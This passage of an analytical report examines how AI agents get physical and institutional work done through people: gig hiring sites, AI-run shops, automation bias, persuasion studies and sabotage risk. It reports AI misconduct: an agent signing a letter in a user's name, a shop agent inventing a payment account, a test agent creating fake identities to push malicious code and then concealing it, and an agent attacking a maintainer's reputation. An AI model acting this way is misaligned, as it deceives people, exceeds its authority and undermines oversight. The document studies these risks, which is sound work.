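| 11 March | 590,000 | about 5,500 jobs done, according to Tani | Becher |
| 31 May | not recorded | 981 listings, 531 of them cancelled | YeckehZaare |
| Early December | 787,000 | no figure | RentAHuman |

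If Tani's figure is right, the site had about one finished job for every 107 profiles by March. The figure comes from the company and may include small online actions such as following an account. YeckehZaare treats the cancelled listings only as requests that customers made and withdrew, so they do not necessarily mean that anyone failed.

The site appears to count worker places rather than listings when it reports its number of bounties. In February its homepage advertised 12,049 bounties, exactly the number of worker places that Mehta and Deshkumar found in their 303 listings. A single listing that sought 500 people to follow a social media account would add 500 to the total. Becher's figure of 11,300 active bounties for March is probably also a count of places, so the number of separate jobs on offer was likely in the hundreds.

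Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to earn money on the site. According to Becher's summary, he heard almost nothing from agents, even after he cut his rate to $5 an hour. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), which seems to describe the same test, reports that two days of effort earned nothing. His experience fits the numbers, though a reporter with a new profile may do worse than an established tasker.

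The work had not gone to competitors either. YeckehZaare also searched two similar sites and found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. A second check in August found no open listings on Human Pages and four on GoHireHumans.

### Errands an AI chose and errands a person chose

A person may have thought of a listing even if it was posted through a software channel. The request for a Pepsi to be brought to David outside a club in Barcelona was presumably David's own idea. Futurism reports that the lobster's release was not strictly automated, and Rogers found that founders were closely directing supposedly independent bots to promote their AI companies. In the launch week, The Decoder found an offer of $100 to hold up a sign in a crowded place announcing that an AI had paid for it. Someone was very likely thinking of the publicity.

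Wilkins's *Jobless Men Keep Going* describes how people overran the board soon after its launch and used it for themselves, although it was meant for AI agents.

The site's labels don't reliably show whether a person or software chose a task. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including all 99 that had come through software. In May, 676 of the 779 task listings had the human label, 72 had an agent or bot label, and 31 had neither. Users or the site assign these labels, and YeckehZaare could not verify them. Of the listings with an agent or bot label, 75.0% were for physical action, compared with 44.7% of those labelled human. But those 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and 30 of them were for research fieldwork, so YeckehZaare treats the difference as something to test on new data.

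The clearest case of an AI choosing an errand itself is one reported by Semafor, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. People had given it the general aim of helping with the event, but it decided on its own to hire someone for the delivery. Cass also acted on its own initiative, though it didn't hire anyone. When Fry's team told it to report a pothole, it filed a complaint and then, without being asked, wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name.

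These are small matters, but the argument about AI acting through people depends on this kind of behaviour, in which an agent turns a broad aim into particular errands that nobody specified. How common this is among paid jobs is unknown. Finding out would require the instructions people gave their agents and the records of what the agents did next, which listings don't provide.

### How splitting a job hides its purpose

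Seven of the February listings were requests from an automated system for people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Anyone might want to know when a library is open, and a tasker who makes the call cannot tell what the answer is for.

Suppose an agent is organising a surprise party for a librarian called Anna. It hires one person to ask when her library closes, another to collect a cake, a third to hang paper lanterns in a rented room, and a fourth to meet some guests at the station. None of them has to lie or keep a secret, because they don't know about the party. Each person sees only one task, and it is the combination of tasks that would reveal the plan.

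Suppose that one in every 1,000 projects on a platform is a surprise party. Suppose also that a request about closing times, a request for a cake and a request for lanterns each appear in half of all parties but in only one in 20 other projects, independently of one another. Each request is then ten times as likely in a party as in another project, so seeing one multiplies the odds of a party by ten.

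- Somebody who sees one request should move from odds of 1 to 999 to odds of 10 to 999, which is a probability of about 1%.
- Somebody who sees all three should move to odds of 1,000 to 999, or about 50%.

The tasker who collects the cake has no reason to suspect a larger plan, but the platform can see that one account paid for all three tasks and could reasonably suspect that they are for a party. Splitting a job therefore hides its purpose much better from the workers than from the platform, unless the customer also spreads the tasks across accounts or platforms.

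Splitting a plan among several people also makes it less reliable. If each of the four taskers does the job properly 80% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all four parts of the party are done properly only 41% of the time. People who don't know the plan's purpose are also poor at fixing it when something goes wrong. If the rented room is locked, the tasker with the cake might try to help by leaving it at the library's front desk.

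### Who is guilty when an AI does the hiring?

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook examines the legal consequences of tasks whose purpose may be hidden. The introduction sets out three scenarios in which an AI agent organises a crime through taskers.

In one case, the user asks for something legal and the agent breaks the law to do it, as in his story of the pyramid scheme. In another, nobody can identify the user, so nobody can tell whether the agent followed its orders. In the last, a user instructs a team of agents, which pass instructions on to other agents and finally to taskers, and each branch has information about only its own part. His detailed analysis adds two more cases, one in which a user plainly intends the crime and one in which a group of users shares control of the agent.

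The doctrine of the innocent agent deals well with a user who intends the crime, because it places guilt on the first person up the chain who knew. A court could convict a user who knowingly works through an AI agent and several unwitting taskers, just as one convicted the husband in Saunders and Archer, the case of the poisoned apple.

Suppose an AI agent hires people for tasks that cause harm, but its user wanted only a legal profit, its developer did not foresee what it would do, and the people it hired thought they were running ordinary errands. The law does not recognise the agent as a person who can have a guilty mind, so there is nobody to convict. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harms done by machines whose behaviour their makers can't predict. Here, no person can fairly be held responsible under the existing rules.

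The taskers' liability depends on what they knew. Krook cites the English judge Lord Goddard, who held that an accomplice "must at least know the essential matters" that make up the offence. A driver hired for a robbery is an accomplice if the agent has told them about it, but not if they believe the van is full of furniture. A court may treat deliberate ignorance as guilty knowledge, so someone who accepts ten times the usual fee on condition of asking no questions is in a worse position than the unsuspecting driver.

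If the user is anonymous, the tasker may be the only person the police can find. Krook warns that the police would then have a strong incentive to hold the tasker responsible. The tasker's messages could also be the best evidence of what the user and the agent did.

Krook probably makes the gap look wider than it is. He considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds the party not liable in nine of the 20 combinations. Five of those nine are the AI agent, which nobody expected to be liable. A gap exists only if every party in the same scenario escapes liability. In his analysis, that requires taskers who know nothing and a user who either has no criminal intent or cannot be found. The gap may also narrow with time. Krook expects that as the dangers of AI agents become common knowledge, users and taskers will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen them. He also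 proposes new forms of liability, which are a matter for lawmakers.

All of this is legal argument, mostly under English law, and his stories about taskers who help an AI commit crimes are invented. Researchers have observed more ordinary requests. Mehta and Deshkumar classified eight of their listings as seeking accounts for fraud and four as seeking people to pose as someone else, for example in job interviews. They saw only the requests and cannot tell whether anyone carried them out. They attribute the intent in these cases to human customers. The offences would also happen largely online, so the listings are poor evidence of physical crime.

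### Errands, skills and secrets

At present, AI agents that hire people get only errands done, and not reliably. An agent can get beer delivered to a convention if people have given it an account and money and a willing tasker is nearby. Nearly half of the task listings in May called for some physical action, so customers want this kind of work.

An AI agent can in principle hire people for skilled work, since a welder can do the same job for a program as for a person. One listing, whose description included the words "I need a body", offered $90 for a 3D modeller to design a shell for a robot companion, and 31 people applied. Some agents also advertised programming jobs. The difficulty is judging the result. An agent can run code to see whether it works, but it can't tell from a photograph whether a weld will hold. It would have to pay a second expert to check the first one's work, and decide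 which of them to believe if they disagreed.

There is even less evidence of AIs hiring people for coordinated work. Reporters and researchers describe single errands or many copies of the same one, such as a series of phone calls. None of these jobs required several hired strangers to do different, interdependent tasks in the right order. Public listings show no projects of that kind, including harmless ones that nobody would have reason to hide. The absence of criminal ones proves little, because a successful operation might leave no trace in the listings.

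The agent's need to check that tasks were done makes secrecy harder. Because it can't visit the scene, it has to rely on photographs, locations and names, which leave records that investigators can use later. Asking for less proof would leave fewer records, but more taskers would take the money without doing the task. Cass's leak suggests that the agent may be worse at keeping secrets than the people it hires.

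Krook points out that an agent with a user's card and login could also hire through established freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, which have working markets and where a tasker would have less reason to wonder who the customer is. The shortage of completed jobs on RentAHuman, a new and much-publicised site, is therefore weak evidence that hiring by AI agents will stay unreliable. More lasting obstacles are the need for somebody's money and identity, and the trail of evidence each job leaves.

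## Acting through a company's own chain of command

An AI whose output guides a company doesn't have to recruit people, as an agent on RentAHuman must. The company already has staff and suppliers who know it, and it can sign contracts in its own name. It may also hold licences that give it access to restricted goods. A pharmacy, for example, can order medicines that no wholesaler would sell to an unlicensed buyer.

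Agents achieve little without these advantages. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it never did, and almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time. A person with $300 and three days might not have earned much either, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to start from nothing than of what the models can do.

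A company's staff are also used to carrying out instructions. In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), the management theorist Chester Barnard used the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that employees accept in advance and follow without asking for reasons. A warehouse worker moves a pallet to another shelf because it is on the day's list, but would question an order to push it into the river. Staff are therefore most likely to carry out an instruction that leads to harm if it looks like ordinary work.

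### From a recommendation to a forklift

Suppose a food wholesaler asks an AI system how to shorten forklift journeys in its warehouse. The system recommends moving the tinned tomatoes to the top shelves of aisle 6 if the beams there can carry 1,200 kilograms per pallet, but they can carry only 800.

| Document | Author | What remains of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | the AI system | the move, the time saved and the condition about the beams |
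| Proposal | an analyst | the move and the time saved |
| Approval | the warehouse manager | "14 layout changes, saving six hours a day" |
| Work order | planning software | "Tinned tomatoes to aisle 6, top level" |

The driver lifts the first pallet into place, the beam bends, and the shelf comes down on somebody below.

Nobody in this story lies or breaks a rule. The analyst leaves out the condition to keep the proposal short, and the manager approves a list of changes without reading the analysis behind each one. The work order has the manager's name on it because the manager approved it. By the time the driver reads it, nothing indicates that the idea came from an AI.

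A driver who knew that the layout came from software with no view of the shelves might have gone to look at them, though knowing this would not have told the driver what the beams could carry. The driver is also best placed to notice the problem, because warehouse shelving often has a plate that states the maximum load. But a driver with a target for pallets per hour may not stop to read it.

An agent that hires strangers has to split up a plan to hide its purpose. A company splits up its work anyway, so the people doing it may not see the purpose even if no one is trying to hide it. But companies keep records, so after the accident an investigator could trace the work order back to the analysis and find the missing condition.

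A human consultant could have made the same recommendation. Software differs mainly in how often it can make one. A consultant might redesign the warehouse once a year, while software can propose a new layout every night, and the manager has no more time to read the proposals than before.

### AI systems that already direct staff

The start-up Andon Labs builds businesses for AI agents to run in order to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Its best-known test is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). An agent called Claudius, a version of the model Claude, chose the stock, set the prices and asked people to refill the fridge, which Andon Labs employees did.

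They had agreed to this in advance, so Claudius had much less trouble getting the physical work done than running the business. Anthropic reported that in the first phase, Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. The shop lost money. Anthropic still thought AI middle managers were plausibly coming soon, because better tools and models could fix many of these failures.

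In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Claudius also got an AI boss, "Seymour Cash", who had to approve its financial decisions. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but granted about eight times as many. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. This is a good reason to doubt that one AI can safely approve the decisions of another built on the same model.

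Andon Labs went further in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna had $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. It picked the stock, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff, sometimes after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It told some applicants that it was an AI only if they asked.

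Luna still depended on people at Andon Labs. Moneywise reports that the company had to sign the lease and continued to approve significant purchases. Andon Labs is also the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay.

Four months later the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had excused 27 late arrivals and approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," one employee said.

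The same leniency led to the case closest to physical harm. According to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), an employee who was saving for a car asked to work every day in May. Luna asked a few questions and agreed, although local law forbids seven working days in a row, and researchers had to reverse the decision. Luna could have exhausted the employee by granting a request, whereas the haulage firm's software exhausted drivers by demanding too much of them.

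Luna's first dismissal, of an employee who was often late, also needed help from people. Luna had written an attendance policy and lost track of it, so researchers told it to search its memory for its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissal. Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness* adds that Luna also offered a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation to dismiss and carried it out, so it would be misleading to call the firing an AI's decision.

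At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona arranged electricity, internet and outdoor seating permits, and opened accounts with bakery wholesalers. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, relays that by May Mona had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup, while sales were $5,700. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, repeats the lab's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode.

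The baristas knew what would happen to eggs in an oven and felt free to object. They also put Mona's odd purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Employees of an ordinary firm might not dare to display their manager's mistakes. If the baristas had obeyed and someone had been hurt, it would have been hard to settle who was responsible. The Washington Times (2026) reports experts' warnings that it is unclear who would be legally liable if a customer got food poisoning.

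Companies outside these experiments use agents for more valuable work. Inc. Russia describes two entrepreneurs in Helsinki whose agent coordinates the construction of a laboratory for about $500,000, buying equipment and dealing with building contractors. The report is second-hand and doesn't say how the project turned out, but it is a better example of coordinated, skilled work than anything on the hiring sites, and the agent can use a company's money and contracts.

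*VIVID* (2026) reports a three-month deployment of a system of agents at a state-owned tourism company in China with more than 1,500 operational staff. The team handling orders shrank from 15–20 people to three, and the time per order fell from ten minutes to under two, including human checks. Fewer than 1% of the 2,375 orders ended in an error. That rate was measured after people had corrected the agents' work, so it doesn't show how often the agents were wrong.

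Companies were using software to manage workers long before they had AI agents. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries and found that 90% of the American firms and 40% of the Japanese firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Colin Lecher, 2019) described a system that measured each worker's pace and could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, though Amazon said supervisors could override it.

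In 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and blamed the pace of work. Amazon called the report misleading. If the staff are right, workers have already been hurt keeping to a pace that software enforced, though Amazon itself chose the goal of moving parcels quickly.

Employees may find such systems harder to question than a human manager. Workers in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) said that people assumed an AI manager's outputs were correct, which made it hard to depart from them. They also said they had fewer chances to ask a manager questions or negotiate an exception. These accounts don't measure how often anyone followed a bad instruction.

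### Do people follow a machine that is wrong?

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments that they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

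Wrong advice can mislead trained professionals as well as students in a simulator, though experience helps. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% and 46% of the time.

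People may also go where a machine directs them. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues (2016) filled a corridor with artificial smoke while a participant was in a nearby room. A robot then pointed the way to an unfamiliar exit. All 26 participants followed it, although half had seen the same robot lose its way minutes earlier. Some may have guessed that a university would not put them in real danger, and a visitor who doesn't know a building has few alternatives.

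In all three experiments, people followed bad advice because they thought it was good, but someone who follows advice to be dishonest knows that it is wrong. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis, Rilke and colleagues, 2024), more than 1,500 people rolled a die in private and reported the number, earning more money for higher numbers. Honest reports average 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people lied without identifying them. Before reporting, some participants read advice, written by a person or a language model, that encouraged honesty or dishonesty.

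Advice to lie made participants lie more, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and telling them that an AI had written it made no difference. Advice to be honest had no clear effect. This suggests that labelling an instruction as AI-generated would do little to protect the people who receive it. But the participants were telling small lies about a die, which hurt nobody they could see, and the money gave them a reason to want the advice.

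*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* by Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues (2025), examined the reverse case, in which people gave the instructions and machines did the reporting. Across 13 studies, the researchers varied how people instructed the machine. About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, but only 12–16% were honest when they could set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit" and leave the reporting to the machine.

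The study therefore shows that a vague goal lets people obtain a dishonest result without having to ask for it, not that people obey AI. A manager can tell a scheduling agent to improve punctuality without ever writing "cut the drivers' breaks". In other studies in the paper, the researchers explicitly told language models and human agents to cheat, and the models usually complied while most of the people refused. A company that replaces people with software in part of its chain of command may therefore lose the refusals those people would have given.

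### What Milgram's experiments can tell us

In 1963, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram published his first experiment on following harmful orders. He told 40 men to give another person electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the highest switch, marked 450 volts.

His later variations are more relevant to companies. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants continued to the highest shock, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than he had asked for. But when participants only did a supporting task while someone else pressed the switch, 37 out of 40 continued to the end. An AI in a company would also give its instructions from a distance, which might make them easier to disobey, but it could rely on employees who each do a small part of the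 work.

Researchers now read these results more cautiously than textbooks once did. In *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), Gina Perry found from the recordings that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people harder. She and colleagues later analysed what participants said they had believed, and found that those who thought the shocks were real were more likely to have stopped. The headline figure of 65% therefore probably exaggerates how many people would knowingly hurt someone.

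Some researchers also doubt that the participants were obeying at all. In a partial replication, Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) found that nobody continued after hearing the experimenter's last line, "You have no other choice, you must go on." The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they thought they were helping science. On this view, an employee who believes in the company's work is more dangerous than one who merely obeys.

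A machine seems to have less authority than a person when it gives orders directly. Cormier, Newman, Nakane and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, had people rename computer files for up to 80 minutes, a task so dull that most wanted to stop. Twelve of 14 people kept going to the end when a human experimenter gave the orders, compared with six of 13 when a small humanoid robot did. The groups were tiny, and renaming files harms nobody. In a company, however, the forklift driver gets the order from the manager, not from a machine.

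### Seventy-two seconds

Much therefore depends on the manager who approves the AI's recommendations. Suppose one manager has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 72 seconds per decision, with no lunch break. If one decision in 10,000 is harmful, the manager will see a harmful one about once every 25 working days, or five weeks.

When only one decision in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees 9,999 harmless ones for each harmful one and learns from them that approving is safe. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured the effect of rarity in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. They asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

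A reviewer who works 250 days a year sees ten harmful decisions in that time and, at a miss rate of 30%, lets three through. The true number might well be higher, because one in 10,000 is far rarer than one in 100, though reading a proposal is a different task from searching a picture.

A more suspicious reviewer will also stop more harmless decisions. If the reviewer stops 1% of them, that is four false alarms a day and 100 in five weeks, to catch at most one harmful decision. Colleagues waiting for those 100 decisions will complain, and a reviewer who wants to keep the job may start to approve more quickly.

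The reviewer could divide the time unevenly. Spending 20 seconds on each decision takes a little over two hours and leaves nearly six for closer reading, enough to give 20 odd-looking decisions an extra 17 minutes each. This is sensible, but it helps only if the harmful decision looks odd, and the proposal to move the tomatoes to aisle 6 would not look odd. Approval rules, which are among the safeguards inside companies, can reduce the load in other ways.

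These numbers are invented, and some real workloads are much lighter. At the tourism company in *VIVID*, three people handled 2,375 orders in three months, or roughly a dozen each per working day. But the pressure on supervisors could rise quickly. Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, quotes an adviser who says he can supervise no more than two or three agents at once but hears others say engineers should be using ten. She adds that agents tend to make mistakes without the error messages that other software displays.

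A reviewer may also feel less responsible for what an AI proposes, and has less reason to read it carefully if they expect the software to be blamed for mistakes. A Boston Consulting Group study, reported by Fortune (2026), found that nearly a third of managers described AI as a teammate or employee, and that staff were more likely to blame such AI "employees" for mistakes.

### The engineers of Topf and Sons

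Overworked reviewers let harm through because they don't see it, but staff at some companies have seen the harm and carried on. J. A. Topf and Sons, a family firm in Erfurt, Germany, made brewery equipment and ovens for town crematoria. From 1939 it supplied ovens to the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. Its ovens at Auschwitz burned the bodies of people the SS had murdered there, and the firm also supplied ventilation for the gas chambers.

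Annegret Schüle, the historian who wrote *Industrie und Holocaust* (2010), examined the firm's records and found no sign that the SS had forced it to accept its SS contracts, which brought in only about 2% of its turnover. Kurt Prüfer, the engineer responsible for the ovens, earned a commission on sales and wanted recognition within the firm. In 1942 his superior, Fritz Sander, designed an oven for continuous mass use on his own initiative and applied for a patent. Karl Schultze, who designed the ventilation, travelled to Auschwitz to get it working. Others in Erfurt drew plans, ordered parts and sent invoices.

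These men had ordinary professional motives for taking part in the crime. The division of labour gave each of them a technical problem, such as airflow or fuel consumption, that he could take pride in solving. But the central engineers visited the camp and knew what their work was for.

Prüfer and the two brothers who ran the firm may also have acted from conviction, since all three had joined the Nazi party in 1933. But the brothers also employed people whom the regime persecuted, including a bookkeeper with a Jewish father. Much of what we know about the engineers' thinking comes from interrogations after the war, when they had good reason to present themselves as mere technicians. Schüle's evidence supports the view that most of them did not need to hate the victims to do the work, but it can't prove what any one man believed.

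Topf's engineers didn't have to supply a murderous aim because their customer, the SS, already had one, with a state and an army behind it. An AI in the customer's place would need its own aim and the money and authority to place orders. The case is good evidence that contractors will do terrible work for such a customer, but it leaves open whether an AI could become one.

### Decisions in large institutions

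An AI that advises a powerful institution might not need to place orders itself, because it could influence the instructions the institution gives. Anthropic considers this in the sabotage risk reports it has published since 2025. It defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to manipulate the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. The report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) treats the manipulation of decisions in major institutions, such as governments, as one possible pathway to catastrophe, and rates the overall risk from that model as very low but not negligible.

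Governments take advice from many people, who disagree and have rivals eager to expose a mistake. To mislead a government, a model would have to slant its advice consistently, in many conversations, without anyone comparing its answers. This can help protect governments if officials consult different sources. But if most departments use the same model, advice that seems to confirm its answer may come from that model too, much as Seymour Cash confirmed Claudius's decisions.

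The low rating is also open to criticism. Anthropic is judging its own product, and it relies partly on evidence that the model has no hidden, persistent aims, which is hard to establish from tests. A rating for one model is also weak evidence about its successors. None of this shows that the rating is wrong, and there is no known case of an AI deliberately slanting a government's decisions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that requires no sabotage. It argues that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and all of these people can strike, leave or refuse. If AI can do more of this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people. Competition pushes each firm to replace staff even if all firms would prefer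 a slower pace. The effects also reinforce one another, because companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

One objection is that people would notice their loss of influence and use their votes, or AI advisers that serve them faithfully, to reverse it. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the same process would weaken these means of correction. That may be true late in the process, but it is less convincing early on, when people still have their jobs and votes. The argument also assumes that AI can replace most human work at a competitive cost. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, people would have decades to respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a mechanism but does not estimate how likely it is.

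A company that needs fewer people has fewer of them to do harm on an AI's behalf, but also fewer who could object. At the tourism company, a strange order once had to pass through a team of at least 15 people and now has to pass through three.

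## Winning people over: persuasion, pressure and loyalty to an AI

People also act for AI systems that neither pay them nor direct them through an employer. The AI may persuade, deceive or threaten them, or they may have grown so fond of a chatbot that they want to help it. Employees are open to the same influences, so a company's checks depend partly on how well its staff resist them.

### Fourteen minutes of conversation

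*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how AI compares with skilled human persuaders. It reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 typed conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a person. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the table shows how much further the other participants' ratings moved than this group's.

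| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. Those 43 improved by only a point, which may have been due to chance.

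The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were bad at noticing when a partner made things up.

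This ability is less mysterious than the "cognitive superpowers" of Bostrom's imagined AI, and it depends on the other person reading. A night janitor who answers the phone can't take in 294 words in a second, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech. They also point out that their participants were strangers to the persuader, so a friend or a trusted doctor might do better than the AI.

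In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

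Giving 21 pence of a bonus to a famous children's charity is easy, because the donor risks nothing and most people would approve of the purpose. An employee who unlocks a storeroom because a chatbot asked could lose their job, and would have to invent an explanation if a colleague walked in. Nobody has measured how quickly the AI's influence shrinks as people have more to lose. The die-rolling experiments described earlier come only a little closer to a risky or criminal act.

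The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. Fading would be a serious problem for an AI that needed the same helpers for half a year, as in Karnofsky's scenario, unless it kept talking to them. It matters much less if the helpers can do what the AI wants before the conversation ends.

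A study of average effects can also miss the few people who could be persuaded, and a harmful plan may need only one helper. Suppose a chatbot could persuade one user in 100,000 to help with such a plan. An experiment with 6,923 participants would probably include no such person, while a service with 100 million users would have about 1,000 of them. But the chatbot would not be able to identify them in advance. If it asked everyone, it would make 99,999 unsuccessful attempts for each success, and many of those users would have screenshots of the request.

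### The maintainer who said no

Someone who gives to charity after hearing an argument knows roughly what they are agreeing to. But someone who lies can get help from people who would refuse if they knew the purpose, and in July 2026 an AI agent tried to get a real person's help this way.

The person maintained an open-source project, which is software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Maintainers decide which changes to accept, so they resemble the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game, except that other people use what maintainers let through.

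The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity puzzle on a simulated network. It ran the test 122 times across seven models, with internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. Staff who reviewed the runs found ten in which an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

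In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project. It looked up the maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. After someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

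The agent lied to people as one way of trying to solve the puzzle, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The incident is better evidence for the argument about AI acting through people than GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker, because this agent found and contacted the people itself.

The conditions were unusual, however. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it had to go beyond the task to solve the puzzle. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, since an agent also went beyond the task in runs where it had what it needed. AISI is not sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. Whether the agent thought the maintainer was fictional matters a great deal for judging its aims, but the maintainer faced the same pressure either way.

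Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), but this figure is also hard to treat as a rate because the nine runs were not separate decisions to break the rules. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the accounts and used them. Most of the actions were part of a single connected series.

Most of the information about the case comes from AISI and the developers, and AISI declined to give interviews to Scientific American. Anthropic did not play the behaviour down, though. Its own assessment, published in October, called it "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

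The agent sought approval for a code change. Giving that approval is a digital act and part of a maintainer's ordinary work. A deceived maintainer would have been an unwitting participant, like the tasker who collects a package.

### An attack on a reputation

An agent had already publicly pressured another maintainer. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and he turned it down. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners.

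The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. It linked to the post in a comment that told him to "judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026).

Shambaugh did not give in, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having anyway. But the post did persuade some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. This is his own rough count, and people who comment on such a quarrel are hardly typical. Still, an agent that can't persuade a maintainer may be able to turn other people against him, and a maintainer with less experience of AI might have found that harder to bear.

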